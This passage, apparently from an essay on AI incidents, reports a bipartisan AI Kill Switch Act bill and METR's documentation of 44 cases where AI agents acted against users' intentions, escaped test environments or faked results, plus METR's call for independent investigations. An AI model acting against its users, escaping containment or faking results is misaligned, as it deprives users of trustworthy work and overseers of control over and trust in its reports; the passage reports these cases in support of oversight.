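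The larger failure did get attention. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that two members of the US Congress, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as a reason for it. Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, so this is only limited evidence that a warning leads to stronger defences.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to investigate the causes more thoroughly, and proposes that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data. Their findings could help developers correct the cause of the behaviour instead of penalising only the cases they have seen.
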